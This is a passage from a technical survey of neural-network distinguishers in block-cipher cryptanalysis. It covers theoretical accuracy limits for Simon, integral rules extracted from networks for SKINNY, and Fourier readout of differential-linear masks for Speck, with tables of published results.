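A classifier that applied only this rule would reject one in six of the pairs it had accepted if any one of the four positions were randomised in both ciphertexts. Randomising a position flips a bit of y half of the time, and a third of those flips turn an allowed ending into the excluded one. All other positions would score zero. The test finds exactly the right bits, but a rule that excluded 00, 01 or 11 instead would produce the same scores. The scores also don't show which bits are XORed together.

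Recovering the rule requires looking at the 16 combinations of the four bits. Benamira and colleagues use small tables to do this for bits they chose with the help of attribution methods, while Bao and colleagues found their rule without importance scores.

Scoring groups of bits would help detect XORs. There are 35,960 ways to choose four of 32 positions, so a computer could test them all. But the relevant bits also depend on the difference. The third bit of y matters for the difference 0x8626/caa4 but not for 0x802a/d4a8, so a score averaged over all pairs mixes the two cases.

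## SIMON: a cipher where theory limits what the network can use

For Simon, Speck's sister cipher, researchers can work out mathematically, in advance, which information can help a network. For Speck, they needed experiments to discover that a network could use more than the difference between two ciphertexts, and four more years to work out what it was using. Gohr's design also works on Simon, and the smallest version of Simon, like that of Speck, is small enough for researchers to calculate a difference table.

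### One round of Simon

Simon32/64 encrypts 32-bit blocks under a 64-bit key, like Speck32/64, but in 32 rounds and without any additions. A round turns the halves l and r into new halves l′ and r′:

l′ = F(l) ⊕ r ⊕ k, where F(l) = ((l ⋘ 1) & (l ⋘ 8)) ⊕ (l ⋘ 2)

r′ = l

The sign & means AND, which compares two words bit by bit and gives 1 only where both have a 1. AND is the only nonlinear operation in the round.

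If one of the two bits entering an AND differs within a pair, the output differs only when the other bit is 1. If both bits differ, the output differs only when the two bits are equal to each other. Each condition holds half the time for random inputs. Unlike a carry, a change in the output cannot travel further in the same round.

*Enhancing Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses the input difference 0x0000/0040, which has a single 1 in the right half. In the first round, this 1 moves to the left half without entering the AND. In the second, it moves from position 6 to position 8, and the AND may also flip positions 7 and 14, each with probability 1/2, so there are four equally likely differences after two rounds. After three rounds, the most common difference is 0x0440/0100, with a probability of about 1/16.

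### Undoing the last round

By the second formula, the right half of a ciphertext is the left half from one round earlier. It contains every bit that entered the last AND, so anyone can compute F of it and XOR the result out of the ciphertext's left half. This leaves the earlier right half XORed with the last round key.

In a pair, that key cancels. Anyone can therefore calculate the complete difference one round earlier:

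Earlier left difference = C_r ⊕ C′_r

Earlier right difference = C_l ⊕ C′_l ⊕ F(C_r) ⊕ F(C′_r)

A Speck ciphertext pair reveals only the right half of the earlier difference, because one input of the last addition remains hidden.

### Why the remaining values are useless

Neumann and colleagues showed that, for a class of ciphers, a neural distinguisher of Gohr's type can use only differential features. Bao and colleagues (2023) say the proof covers Simon32/64. The reason it holds for this cipher is simple to explain if the round keys are random and independent of each other.

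Undoing the last round loses no information, because anyone can redo it. A ciphertext pair is therefore equivalent to three pieces of data:

- the 32-bit difference one round earlier
- the first ciphertext's left half one round earlier
- the first ciphertext's right half one round earlier, XORed with the last round key

The last round key appears only in the third piece, so that piece is random whatever the other two are. The second-to-last round key cancels in the difference and appears only in the second piece, so that piece is random too. Both pieces are equally random in real and random pairs, so only the difference can help tell the two kinds of pair apart.

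The same argument fails for Speck, because nobody can undo its last addition without the key, and the known value y affects which differences that addition produces.

The argument also applies to any cipher where independent key bits make the remaining values random for every possible difference. The simplest example is a cipher whose last step XORs an independent key into the whole block. Each ciphertext then looks random whatever the difference is, so the ciphertext difference contains all the useful information. In Simon, one has to undo a round first. Speck and GIFT do not meet the condition, because their ciphertexts reveal some but not all of the values at the last nonlinear step.

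### From a distance to an accuracy limit

Neumann and colleagues also examined the link between a network's accuracy and a standard distance between distributions. For Simon, the total variation distance turns the argument above into an exact limit. Karpman (2023), in *A short introduction to provable security in symmetric cryptography*, defines it together with a distinguisher's advantage, which is the gap between how often it answers "real" for real pairs and how often it does so for random ones. For a distinguisher that does no worse than guessing:

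accuracy = ½ + ½ · advantage

No advantage can exceed the distance, so a trained network's advantage is a lower limit on the distance, even if the cipher is too large for anyone to calculate the distance itself. For example, an accuracy of 60% means that the distance is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error.

For Simon, the two random 16-bit values drop out of the calculation. Let p(δ) and u(δ) be the probabilities of the earlier difference δ for real and random pairs. Each of the 2³² combinations of the two values is equally likely, so the distance between complete ciphertext pairs is

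½ · Σ 2³² · |p(δ) · 2⁻³² − u(δ) · 2⁻³²| = ½ · Σ |p(δ) − u(δ)|

The right-hand side is the distance between the differences one round earlier, so the best accuracy at r rounds is the accuracy of the difference table for r − 1 rounds.

A Simon network can use only differences, yet it can do much better than the difference table for the same number of rounds, because the differences it can use are those from one round earlier. It needs the ciphertext values to work out these differences but can't use them for anything else.

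### The networks and the tables

Bao, Guo and colleagues calculated the row of the difference table for their input difference at up to 11 rounds. They trained Gohr's residual design and a squeeze-and-excitation network, which also learns how strongly to weight each of its internal features:

| Rounds | Squeeze-and-excitation network | Gohr's design | Table, same rounds | Table, one round fewer |
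|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 98.0% | 98.2% | 84.7% | 99.2% |
| 8 | 81.5% | 79.1% | 66.3% | 84.7% |
| 9 | 65.2% | 63.0% | 56.8% | 66.3% |
| 10 | 56.1% | not given | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| 11 | 51.7% | not given | 50.4% | 52.0% |

(Their text gives 63.25% for the squeeze-and-excitation network at nine rounds, but their results table gives 65.15%.)

Every one of these networks does worse than the table for one round fewer, which is the fairer comparison because anyone can undo one round. Their results look much stronger than Gohr's on Speck when compared with the table for the same number of rounds. At nine rounds, the squeeze-and-excitation network leads that table by 8.3 percentage points, while Gohr's largest lead on Speck was 3, but the network gets its lead only by undoing that one round.

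Bao, Guo and colleagues took the results as a sign that the network can "decrypt" the last round up to the key, but learns nothing beyond the differences. The accuracies alone are weak evidence for this, since a network could reach 65% in some other way. They are much stronger evidence when combined with the theory, because no procedure that sees only ciphertext differences can exceed 56.8% at nine rounds, and the only additional information that helps is the difference one round earlier. The network must therefore have extracted at least part of that difference, although its accuracy does not show how.

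Another experiment helps to explain why the networks fall short of the limit. Bao, Guo and colleagues gave the network the two left halves and the difference between the right halves from one round earlier, so that it didn't have to undo the last round itself. This raised the accuracy from 65.2% to 65.9% for nine rounds and from 56.1% to 56.6% for ten. In both cases it closed nearly two thirds of the gap to the table, so difficulty in undoing the round seems to cause more of the shortfall than difficulty in learning the differences.

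One possible reason is that the AND combines bits seven places apart, while each layer in Gohr's residual blocks passes information only to neighbouring columns.

Accuracy also depends on training. Gohr's design reached 61.1% at nine rounds with his original learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training, and 63.0% with a smaller one. *A Cipher-Agnostic Neural Training Pipeline with Automated Finding of Good Input Differences* (Bellini, Gerault and colleagues, 2023) lists a residual network by Neumann and colleagues that reached 66.1% at nine rounds, after training on about ten million pairs, and 52.0% at eleven. If their input difference was equivalent to 0x0000/0040, these results almost reach the limit.

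Bellini and colleagues also built a network called DBitNet that does not rely on the cipher's division into 16-bit words. It reached 51.8% accuracy on eleven-round Simon and 51.4% on eight-round Speck, the latter matching Gohr's Speck network. So a network can learn to distinguish either cipher without having the word structure built in.

*Improved (Related-key) Differential-based Neural Distinguishers for SIMON and SIMECK Block Ciphers* (2022) reports a higher figure, 56.1% at eleven rounds, but its network has an easier task because it receives eight ciphertext pairs at once. The network can combine evidence from all eight pairs, so this result does not contradict the limit for a single pair.

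### Is the table accurate enough to serve as a limit?

The calculated tables depend on the Markov assumption. *Deep Learning Assisted Differential Cryptanalysis for the Lightweight Cipher SIMON* argues that Simon is not a Markov cipher and that neural networks should therefore do better than conventional distinguishers, whose probabilities are often inaccurate for non-Markov ciphers.

With independent round keys, the round-by-round calculation is exact for Simon, even though Simon does not meet the formal definition of a Markov cipher. That definition concerns a single round and its own key, and Simon's round key is mixed in after the AND, too late to randomise the AND's input bits. The previous round key has already randomised them, because it is mixed into the whole left half, which supplies all the inputs of the next AND. Each AND therefore receives fresh random bits whatever the earlier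 differences were.

The calculation is less reliable for Speck, where the same 16-bit round key enters both halves and so cannot randomise the two inputs of the next addition independently. Bao, Guo and colleagues likewise suspected that the Markov calculation might already be accurate for Simon, and that its inaccuracy for Speck might explain some of the network's advantage there. Later work on Speck's last addition found a better explanation for that advantage.

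The real Simon derives all its round keys from one 64-bit key. The round keys are therefore not fully independent, and a network could in principle exceed the limit by exploiting the key schedule. The results above show no sign of this, since even the best are at or just below the table for one round fewer.

### The block-by-block replacement on Simon

Benamira and colleagues also applied their readable replacement, which combines many small probability tables with decision trees, to eight-round Simon. It was 82.2% accurate, compared with 83.4% for their neural network, and the two gave the same answer for 92.4% of pairs.

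The network's 83.4% is only 1.3 percentage points below the limit of 84.7%, assuming an equivalent input difference. The network is 17.1 points above the ordinary eight-round table and the replacement is 15.9 points above it, so the replacement has about 93% of the network's advantage over the table, compared with about two thirds on Speck.

The remaining loss of 1.2 points is larger than the replacement's loss on Speck at five or six rounds, so the method does not explain Simon better in every respect. Most of the advantage on Simon comes from undoing the last round, and small tables can do part of this. One bit of the earlier right half's difference depends on only eight ciphertext bits, which fit easily into a table for 16 selected bits.

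The replacement also disagrees with the network on 7.6% of pairs, more than the small gap in accuracy suggests. Given their accuracies, the network must be right and the replacement wrong on about 4.4% of all pairs, and the reverse must be true on about 3.2%. The replacement has learned much of the same information as the network but makes partly different mistakes.

### What an explanation may contain

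Gohr's design can find different kinds of structure in different ciphers. It learned to combine differences with a known value on Speck, while on Simon it learned to use an earlier difference that the ciphertexts fully reveal. The explanation for Speck therefore does not apply to Simon, so it is not a general account of what such networks learn.

Simon also shows that a correct test result can be misread. On Simon, the best possible distinguisher would pass Gohr's real-differences experiment, because blinding the right halves changes the inputs of the last AND and therefore the difference calculated for one round earlier. The result would correctly show that the distinguisher uses more than the ciphertext difference, but not that the ciphertext values contain any information beyond the difference one round earlier.

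XORing the same random word into the left halves of both ciphertexts has the same effect as changing the last round key, so it should not reduce the best distinguisher's accuracy. Doing the same to the right halves hides the inputs of the AND and leaves only the ciphertext difference. At nine rounds, this would reduce the best possible accuracy from 66.3% to 56.8%.

We therefore know part of what an interpretability method should find in a good Simon network. The left halves should matter through their difference, while individual bits of the right halves should matter because they determine the effect of the last AND. An explanation that attributes the network's accuracy to any other property of the values must be wrong, unless that property comes from the key schedule.

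However, the theory doesn't specify how the network performs the calculation. A trained network can also respond to useless bits, which would lower its accuracy or leave it unchanged. If an attribution method gives such a bit a high score, the score may therefore correctly reflect a flaw in the network. To check, researchers would have to change that bit and observe the network's output, because the proof covers only what the bit can contribute to accuracy.

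## SKINNY: a learned feature turned into a classical result

For Simon, cryptographers could work out in advance what information a network can use. For SKINNY, another lightweight cipher, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a network first, worked out an exact rule from its behaviour, and then proved the rule without the network. *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis*, published at EUROCRYPT 2026, uses integral cryptanalysis, which works with sums over whole sets of plaintexts instead of differences between two.

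### Sums that are the same for every key

In integral cryptanalysis, an analyst encrypts a structured set of plaintexts under one key and XORs the ciphertexts together. The plaintexts usually share most of their bits, while the remaining "active" bits run through every possible combination, so four active bits give 16 plaintexts. The analyst looks for a balanced bit, which is a ciphertext bit whose XOR over the set is 0 for every key. With random data, the XOR would be 0 only half of the time, so a balanced bit makes a distinguisher.

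Any ciphertext bit can be written as an XOR of products of plaintext and key bits. Suppose the plaintext bits a and b are active. The product ab is 1 for only one of their four combinations, so its sum over all four is 1. The term a is 1 for two of the four, so its sum is 0, and the same is true of ka for any key bit k. Derbez and Fouque (2020) explain in *Increasing Precision of Division Property* that the sum is always 0 exactly when no term contains all the active bits. Each round multiplies more bits together, so after enough rounds every ciphertext bit has terms that contain all the active bits.

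The complete formula soon becomes too long to write out, so researchers use the division property, a method Todo introduced in 2015 for tracking which products could still appear. If it shows that no term with all the active bits can appear, the bit is balanced. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the simplest form of the method ignores that equal terms cancel.

A search can also miss a distinguisher because the XOR of several bits may be balanced even though none of the bits is. Derbez and Fouque give this example:

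b₀ = x ⊕ y ⊕ xy ⊕ xz

b₁ = x ⊕ z ⊕ xz ⊕ yz

b₂ = y ⊕ xy ⊕ yz

If x is active, the three sums are 1 ⊕ y ⊕ z, 1 ⊕ z and y, which all depend on the other bits. But b₀ ⊕ b₁ ⊕ b₂ equals z, so its sum over the two values of x is always 0. A 64-bit ciphertext has 2⁶⁴ possible XORs of this kind, too many to try one by one.

### What the network received

SKINNY-64-64 encrypts 64-bit blocks under a 64-bit key in 32 rounds. It arranges the block in a four-by-four grid of 4-bit cells, numbered 0 to 15 row by row. Each round applies an S-box to every cell, XORs key bits into the upper two rows, rotates the rows, and mixes each column by XORing some of its cells together.

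In the main experiment, cell 15 took all 16 values across a set of 16 plaintexts, while the other 60 bits stayed fixed. The network had to distinguish these sets from sets of 16 plaintexts with the same fixed bits but a random value in cell 15 of each plaintext. Every set had its own random key.

The network received 256 bits computed from the 16 ciphertexts, rather than the ciphertexts themselves. Each input bit corresponds to one of the 16 cells and one of the 16 subsets of that cell's four bits. To compute it, the researchers multiplied the bits in the subset together in each ciphertext and XORed the 16 results. Only 64 of the input bits are sums of single ciphertext bits, and nearly all the others are sums of products.

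This encoding makes integral properties directly visible to the network and removes most other regularities it might have used. The network could therefore be simple, with three fully connected layers of 256, 64 and 1 units and about 82,000 weights. Zhang and colleagues trained it on a million sets.

### Sixteen input bits, eight equations

At seven rounds, the network reached an accuracy of 99.8%. It accepted 100% of the structured sets and rejected 99.6% of the random ones.

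The perfect true positive rate suggests that the network had learned a rule that every structured set obeys. The network wrongly accepted about 0.4% of the random sets, or one in 256. Random data would meet eight independent yes-or-no conditions at that rate, so the rule may consist of eight such conditions.

Zhang and colleagues then used the bit sensitivity test, which randomises one input bit at a time, and found that only 16 of the 256 bits mattered. These were the sums of the individual bits in cells 1, 6, 13 and 14. The researchers saw that, in structured sets, the four sums for cell 1 always equalled those for cell 13, and the four for cell 6 always equalled those for cell 14.

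The 16 bits therefore form eight pairs, and each pair must satisfy one equation. Randomising either bit of a pair breaks its equation, so the test marks both bits. As with Speck, it doesn't show which bits are paired.

The researchers later derived the equations automatically. They trained another network on only the 16 bits, ran it on all 65,536 possible inputs, and used a standard program to simplify the results into a logical formula. The formula consisted of exactly the same eight equations. It gives the second network's answer to every possible input, but it doesn't describe how the weights produce that answer, and the original network may behave slightly differently.

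SKINNY's structure also explains the equations. Its mixing step makes cell 1 the XOR of three cells in the column and cell 13 the XOR of two of the same three. XORing cells 1 and 13 leaves only the third, and XORing cells 6 and 14 also leaves a single cell. Both remaining cells come from the lower two rows, where SKINNY adds no key bits. The rule therefore means that the outputs of two particular S-boxes in the seventh round sum to zero over the 16 plaintexts.

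### Proving the rule without the network

Anyone can test the rule by encrypting 16 plaintexts under one key and computing eight sums. If the sums were random, the probability that all eight would be 0 for ten keys in a row would be only 2⁻⁸⁰. But testing can't cover every key.

For a proof, Zhang and colleagues wrote each XOR of ciphertext bits as a formula in the bits one round earlier. For the first bits of cells 1 and 13, which are ciphertext bits 4 and 52, this gives

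b₄ ⊕ b₅₂ = s₅₆s₅₇ ⊕ s₅₆ ⊕ s₅₇ ⊕ s₅₉ ⊕ 1

where s₅₆ to s₅₉ are the bits of one cell after six rounds. The constant 1 appears 16 times in the sum and cancels. The researchers used the division property to check that each of the other four terms sums to zero after six rounds, which proves the equation for every key.

With four active bits, the simple division property found distinguishers for only six rounds because it did not account for cancellations, while an exact method had too many terms to handle. Zhang and colleagues improved on both by using exact formulas for the last one or two rounds, where cancellations between ciphertext bits matter, and the simpler method for the earlier rounds. The distinguishers found with the network gave them a benchmark, since a good search should find these too.

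They applied the same process to eight rounds with two active cells, which gives 2⁸ plaintexts. They used the network to find an XOR of three ciphertext bits that is balanced, and proved that it is by going back two rounds.

The proof makes this a stronger case than the explanations of Gohr's Speck network. Benamira and colleagues' replacement for that network agreed with it on 97.5% of pairs, but this did not establish whether the replacement had captured what gave the network its advantage. The SKINNY rule is an exact statement about the cipher that a single counterexample would refute, and a reader can check its proof without knowing anything about the network.

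The evidence that the network uses the rule is also good. The eight equations match the network's two error rates and all 16 sensitive bits, and they reproduce all of the second network's answers.

### Comparison with earlier results

Zhang and colleagues then looked for longer distinguishers. They had noticed that the bits in a balanced XOR always came from the same column and had the same position within their cells, so they had only 15 XORs to check for each group of four bits, instead of 2⁶⁴ in total. With 60 active plaintext bits, they found balanced XORs after 11 rounds. Testing these would take about a billion billion encryptions for a single key, so this result is supported by a proof but not by an experiment.

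| Rounds of SKINNY-64-64 | Plaintexts, earlier classical result | Plaintexts, Zhang and colleagues | Found with a network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2⁸ | 2⁴ | yes |
| 8 | 2¹⁵ | 2⁸ | yes |
| 11 | 2⁶³ | 2⁶⁰ | no, by the improved search |

The earlier seven-round result concerned single ciphertext bits, which cannot express the rule the network found. The results for eight and eleven rounds came from Derbez and Fouque, who did allow XORs. Zhang and colleagues suggested that imprecise search methods might explain the difference in the number of plaintexts.

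At least part of it has a simpler explanation. Derbez and Fouque designed their program to find out whether any distinguisher exists, and they wrote that they had not tried to reduce the number of plaintexts. They ran some separate searches for smaller sets, but in those searches each of the four 16-bit groups of plaintext bits had 0, 15 or 16 active bits. The smallest set the program could have found was therefore 2¹⁵ plaintexts, the size it found for eight rounds, and it never tested a set of 2⁸.

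The first version of the paper, from May 2025, called a 12-round distinguisher the longest known for SKINNY-64-64. But *Strong and Tight Security Guarantees against Integral Distinguishers*, by Hebborn, Lambin and colleagues, had already listed one of that length. They pointed out that Derbez and Fouque's 11-round distinguisher can be extended by one round because SKINNY has no key addition before its first S-boxes. That distinguisher works for every key, whereas the new one gives a zero sum only about 62.5% of the time. The same extension should work for the new one, which would take it to 13 rounds, though still not for every key.

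Hebborn and colleagues also proved that if every round XORs an independent key into the whole block, no distinguisher of this kind can work for every key at 13 rounds or more. SKINNY adds key bits to only half of the block, but the final paper by Zhang and colleagues reports that their search reaches the theoretical limit on a modified version that meets the condition. The older 11-round distinguishers also reach it, since Hebborn and colleagues confirmed that such distinguishers exist for the modified cipher. The new distinguishers therefore improve on the older ones mainly by using fewer plaintexts, not by covering more rounds for every key.

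The distinguishers also led to better key-recovery attacks. The first version of the paper reported an attack on 15 rounds of the SKINNY versions whose key is as long as the block, and the final version reported one on 16, which Zhang and colleagues count as two rounds more than the best earlier result in the same setting. They say that Hadipour, Eichlseder and colleagues had attacked 18 rounds in *Improved Search for Integral, Impossible Differential and Zero-Correlation*, but in a setting where the attacker can also choose a tweak, an additional public input to the cipher.

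### Rules that are harder to read

The seven-round rule was easy to extract because it always holds and involves only 16 input bits. Two other experiments in the same paper lacked one of these advantages.

In the first, the researchers kept one active cell but increased the number of rounds to eight. Accuracy dropped to 57.6%, and the sensitivity test identified six bits in two groups of three. A network trained on either group alone accepted 62.7% of the structured sets. The researchers checked one group on ten million structured sets and found that the XOR of its three bits summed to zero in the same proportion, 62.7%.

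They could also explain this number. When they traced the XOR back two rounds, the only terms that might not sum to zero were each multiplied by one of two key bits. If both key bits are 0, which happens for a quarter of keys, these terms vanish and the sum is certainly 0. Otherwise it is 0 about half of the time:

¼ · 1 + ¾ · ½ = 0.625

This explains the cipher's behaviour well, but it doesn't fully describe the first eight-round network. A classifier that used only the two XORs would accept roughly 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of random sets, because random sets produce each of the four possible combinations about equally often. The network accepted 34.1%, so it must have been using the six bits in a more complicated way or using other bits as well.

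In the second experiment, the researchers returned to seven rounds but gave the network only the sums for cell 6, including the sums of products. The network was right 76.3% of the time. They again converted it into a logical formula, but this one had 490 clauses, and they could not read a rule from it. An exact description of what a network does can therefore be too complicated to serve as an explanation.

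Instead, they used the shortest clauses as hints and checked which combinations of bits could be balanced. They then went through all 65,536 possible functions of the cell's four bits and reported two that sum to zero with probability 62.5%, each again depending on two key bits. If the sums otherwise behave like independent coin flips, these two functions would allow an accuracy of only about 58%, which would leave most of the network's advantage over guessing unexplained.

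### Was the network necessary?

People did much of the work behind the SKINNY result. They chose the type of structure to look for, computed the sums that would reveal it, and decided which plaintext cell to make active. After the network detected a pattern at seven rounds with only 16 plaintexts, they paired up the bits, wrote down the equations, improved the search method and proved the result. The 11-round distinguisher came from their own observation about where the bits lie.

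Ordinary linear algebra can also find the seven-round rule, without a neural network. In *Improving Neural-Inspired Integral Distinguishers via a Linear-Algebraic Approach*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed the sums of the ciphertext bits for many independent keys, wrote the sums for each key as one row of a matrix, and solved for the XORs that are 0 in every row. On SKINNY and six other ciphers, the method recovered known distinguishers and found combinations that conventional analyses had missed.

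It also needs far less data. Each additional key rules out about half of the remaining false candidates, so a hundred keys should eliminate practically all the unbalanced XORs among the 2⁶⁴ possible ones. With 16 plaintexts per key, that is 1,600 encryptions, compared with 16 million for the network's training set. However, this method finds only XORs that are always 0, while the network also picked up traces of rules that hold only some of the time.

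Wang, Hadipour and Gerhalter (2026) have since improved the search for combinations without using a neural network. In *On Extending Integral Distinguishers*, they note that most methods still test one output expression at a time. By checking combinations together, they extended the best integral distinguishers for Simon and Speck by one round at every standard block size.

More complicated rules may not help an attacker much. In *Generalized Integral Properties* (2026), Chai, Hu and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original SKINNY paper, studied rules that include products of bits. On SKINNY-64-64, these rules eliminated more wrong keys, but they also prevented a standard shortcut that lets attackers split the computation into smaller parts. The resulting attack was no better than one using simple XORs.

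## Reading linear masks out of a trained network

The rules researchers extracted from the SKINNY networks were XORs of ciphertext bits. Networks trained on ciphertext differences also contain readable XORs, which correspond to the linear masks of differential-linear cryptanalysis, much as Benamira and colleagues had conjectured for Speck. Peyrin and colleagues tried to use such masks to build a distinguisher for many more rounds than the network covers. The attempt mostly failed, but the failure is informative because they had an expert's solution to compare with.

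### Linear masks and correlation

A linear mask selects some bits of a value, and the analyst looks at the XOR of those bits. In random data, this XOR is 0 half of the time. In differential-linear cryptanalysis, the analyst applies the linear mask to the difference between two ciphertexts and measures the bias as a correlation:

correlation = 2 · P(XOR is 0) − 1

A correlation of 0 means no bias, while 1 or −1 means that the XOR never changes.

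For example, Gohr's input difference can produce eight differences in Speck's left half after two rounds. Bit 9 is 1 in all of them except 0x8100, which occurs half the time, so bit 9 has a correlation of 0. But bits 9 and 10 differ only in 0x8300, which occurs a quarter of the time, so their XOR is 0 three quarters of the time and has a correlation of 2 · ¾ − 1 = ½.

After more rounds, biased XORs still commonly include a bit with little or no bias of its own. In *Differential-Linear Approximation Semi-Unconstrained Searching and Partition Tree*, Chen, Bao and Yu tested all 41,448 linear masks of up to four bits on five-round Speck32/64, using Gohr's input difference. They found 785 with a correlation stronger than 1/16. About 60% of these include at least one bit that is not biased that strongly on its own.

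### From scores to linear masks

Fourier analysis can find such XORs in a trained network. It breaks a function of bits down into XORs, much as the better-known kind breaks a sound down into pure tones. The function here is the network's score for a difference δ. For a linear mask γ, write γ·δ for the XOR of the selected bits. The Fourier coefficient of γ is the average, over all possible differences, of

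score(δ) · (−1)^(γ·δ)

The coefficient is large if the score tends to be higher for one value of the XOR than for the other. Together, the coefficients of all linear masks describe the function completely. If the output is yes or no, coded as 1 and −1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so at most 100 linear masks can have coefficients of 0.1 or more.

There is a good mathematical reason to expect these linear masks to be the ones cryptanalysts already use. Suppose a network sees only 32-bit differences and its score s is exactly the probability that a pair is real. The odds s/(1 − s) then say how much more common the difference is among real pairs than among random ones. If p(δ) is its probability among real pairs, the odds are practically

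s/(1 − s) = 2³² · p(δ) = Σ correlation(γ) · (−1)^(γ·δ)

where the sum runs over all linear masks. The Fourier coefficients of the odds are therefore exactly the differential-linear correlations. A real network only approximates the probabilities, and the coefficients of its raw score follow the correlations less closely, so someone still has to check each linear mask by encrypting pairs and counting.

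Trying every linear mask is impossible for a 128-bit block. In 1991, Kushilevitz and Mansour published an algorithm that avoids this search by deciding on one bit at a time. It splits the linear masks into those that include the first bit and those that don't, and estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group. It drops any group whose sum is too small for the group to contain a large coefficient, then splits the remaining groups by the next bit. The estimates require evaluating the function at chosen inputs, which is possible with a neural network.

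The same approach can be applied to networks that aren't trained on ciphers. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) proposes computing a Fourier spectrum over a layer's activation patterns in an ordinary network to find features spread across many neurons. The advantage of using a cipher is that anyone can measure the true correlation of whatever the method returns.

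### Checking the linear masks

Peyrin and colleagues first made the network easier to interpret. Their version, Conv1DFully, has no residual blocks, and its first layer works along the bits of the ciphertext difference. On Speck32/64, the most important differential-linear feature remained after these changes.

They then tested the readout on SipHash, a keyed hash function for short messages that, like Speck, consists of additions, rotations and XORs. They measured the correlation of every mask in a set of linear masks with few bits, and compared the ranked list with the masks they had extracted from trained networks. The extracted masks were concentrated near the top of the list and included several of the strongest. This is good evidence that the method finds real biases, but weaker evidence that it finds all the important ones, because it may have missed some of the strongest masks on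 the list and the list excludes masks with many bits.

*Local Constraints Behind Fourier Analysis of Neural Distinguishers for SPECK32/64* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies Fourier analysis to a network that receives complete ciphertext pairs, so the linear masks for the two ciphertexts can differ, as in Chen and Yu's extended table. The paper rewrites the XORs with the largest coefficients in terms of the inputs and output of Speck's last addition. This separates the XORs that depend only on differences from those that also depend on values, and specific carry conditions explain the biases of both. The result connects the Fourier readout to the known-value explanation by Bao and colleagues.

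Hwang and colleagues also trained a network on a task where they knew in advance that differences could not help. The task came from the boomerang attack, which works with four related ciphertexts at a time. The network received only two of the four, and the researchers matched the two classes so that the same ciphertext differences occurred in both. As expected, Fourier analysis of this network gave XORs that depend on values, and the researchers traced these XORs to borrows in a subtraction.

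### Two networks from the same code

A list of linear masks says which XORs a network responds to, but the network also has to combine them. *Approximating neural distinguishers using differential-linear imbalance* (2024) shows how much depends on this step. The researchers searched for biased XORs on Speck32/64 without using a neural distinguisher, and kept the most informative. They gave only these XORs to several simple classifiers and counted how often each gave the same answer as Gohr's network. They also trained a second copy of Gohr's network with his unchanged code:

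| Rounds | Second copy of Gohr's network | Small network on the XORs | Weighted sum of the XORs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.5% | 98.2% | 93.7% |
| 6 | 97.0% | 95.5% | 78.1% |
| 7 | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.6% |

The weighted sum in the last column is logistic regression, which gives each XOR a fixed weight. At six rounds it was 70.1% accurate, worse than the difference table, while the small network reached 78.3% with XORs of the same kind. The XORs carry most of the useful information, but what each one indicates depends on the others, and a ranked list doesn't show this dependence.

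At seven rounds, the second copy was almost as accurate as the original, 61.4% compared with 61.6%, yet the two disagreed on one pair in twelve. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the random weights from which training starts. Much of it probably concerns pairs that score close to 0.5.

The second copy also gives a more realistic standard than 100% agreement for judging Benamira and colleagues' readable replacement. By that standard, the replacement did very well at five rounds, with 97.5% agreement, but noticeably less well at six, with 93.1%.

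### Eighteen rounds of Speck128

Peyrin and colleagues' main experiment was on Speck128/128, which has 128-bit blocks and keys. They note that neural methods have not yet clearly covered more rounds than the best comparable classical analyses. A network might still help by suggesting linear masks for a longer classical distinguisher, which would be useful because the automatic search tools are slow. *Fully Automated Differential-Linear Attacks against ARX Ciphers* (Bellini, Gerault and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first fully automatic tool and reached 11 rounds of Speck32/64, but Chen and colleagues found no results from tools of this type for Speck128.

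A long differential-linear distinguisher has three parts. In the first, the input difference leads to a chosen middle difference with probability p. In the second, the middle difference makes the XOR selected by a linear mask biased, with correlation r. In the third, a linear approximation with correlation q connects this XOR to an XOR of ciphertext bits. The approximation has to work for both ciphertexts in the pair, so q counts twice:

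total correlation ≈ p · r · q²

Chen and colleagues published the first such distinguishers for 18 rounds of Speck128. Both use five rounds, then eight, then five:

| Linear mask after the middle part | p | r | q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bits 5 and 77 | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻⁵·⁸¹ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁵·⁸¹ |
| bits 7 and 79 | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻⁷·⁷⁰ | 2⁻¹¹ | 2⁻⁵⁹·⁷⁰ |

In the first row, r is about 0.018, so the XOR of the two bits is 0 about 50.9% of the time. The total is so small that detecting it would take around 2¹¹² pairs. These distinguishers are therefore theoretical, although the researchers measured r in experiments.

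Peyrin and colleagues took the known 18-round distinguisher with this division, presumably the stronger of the two, and trained a network on the eight middle rounds with the same middle difference. Its only inputs were differences. Repeated runs revealed several linear masks with substantially stronger correlations over these eight rounds than the mask the experts had chosen. But when the researchers extended these masks through the last five rounds, the total correlations were considerably weaker.

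The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a linear mask had a middle correlation of 2⁻¹·⁸¹, 16 times as strong as the experts' 2⁻⁵·⁸¹. It would still be weaker overall if its q were below 2⁻¹², a quarter of the experts' q. Even with a perfect middle correlation (r = 1), it would be weaker if its q were below about 2⁻¹²·⁹.

The experts' linear masks seem well suited to the rounds that follow. Bit 77 is position 13 of the left half, and Speck128 rotates the left half eight places to the right before the next addition. The rotation moves the bit to position 5, where the addition combines it with bit 5 of the right half. Bits 7 and 79 line up in the same way. Apart from the carry, the XOR of two input bits at the same position equals the sum's bit at that position, so the next round can turn this XOR into another that involves few bits. A network trained on the eight middle rounds gains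 nothing from this alignment.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, took the last rounds into account from the start. They looked for good linear approximations of the third part without fixing the linear mask in the middle, then measured the middle correlation of each candidate. They considered only middle differences with a single 1 or two adjacent 1s, so their choice is the best known but may not be the best possible.

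The comparison also depends on how one estimates q. Peyrin and colleagues extended each linear mask along a single route. Lv, Jin and Cui explain in *A MIQCP-Based Automatic Search Algorithm for Differential-Linear Trails of ARX Ciphers* that an exact total would require going through all intermediate linear masks, which is infeasible. Single-route estimates can be far from the measured value. For 11 rounds of Speck48, Lv, Jin and Cui estimated a correlation of 2⁻²⁰·⁴⁶ but measured 2⁻¹⁷·⁵⁵, which is more than seven times as strong. Some of the network's linear masks may therefore be better than estimated.

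### Nine runs out of thirty

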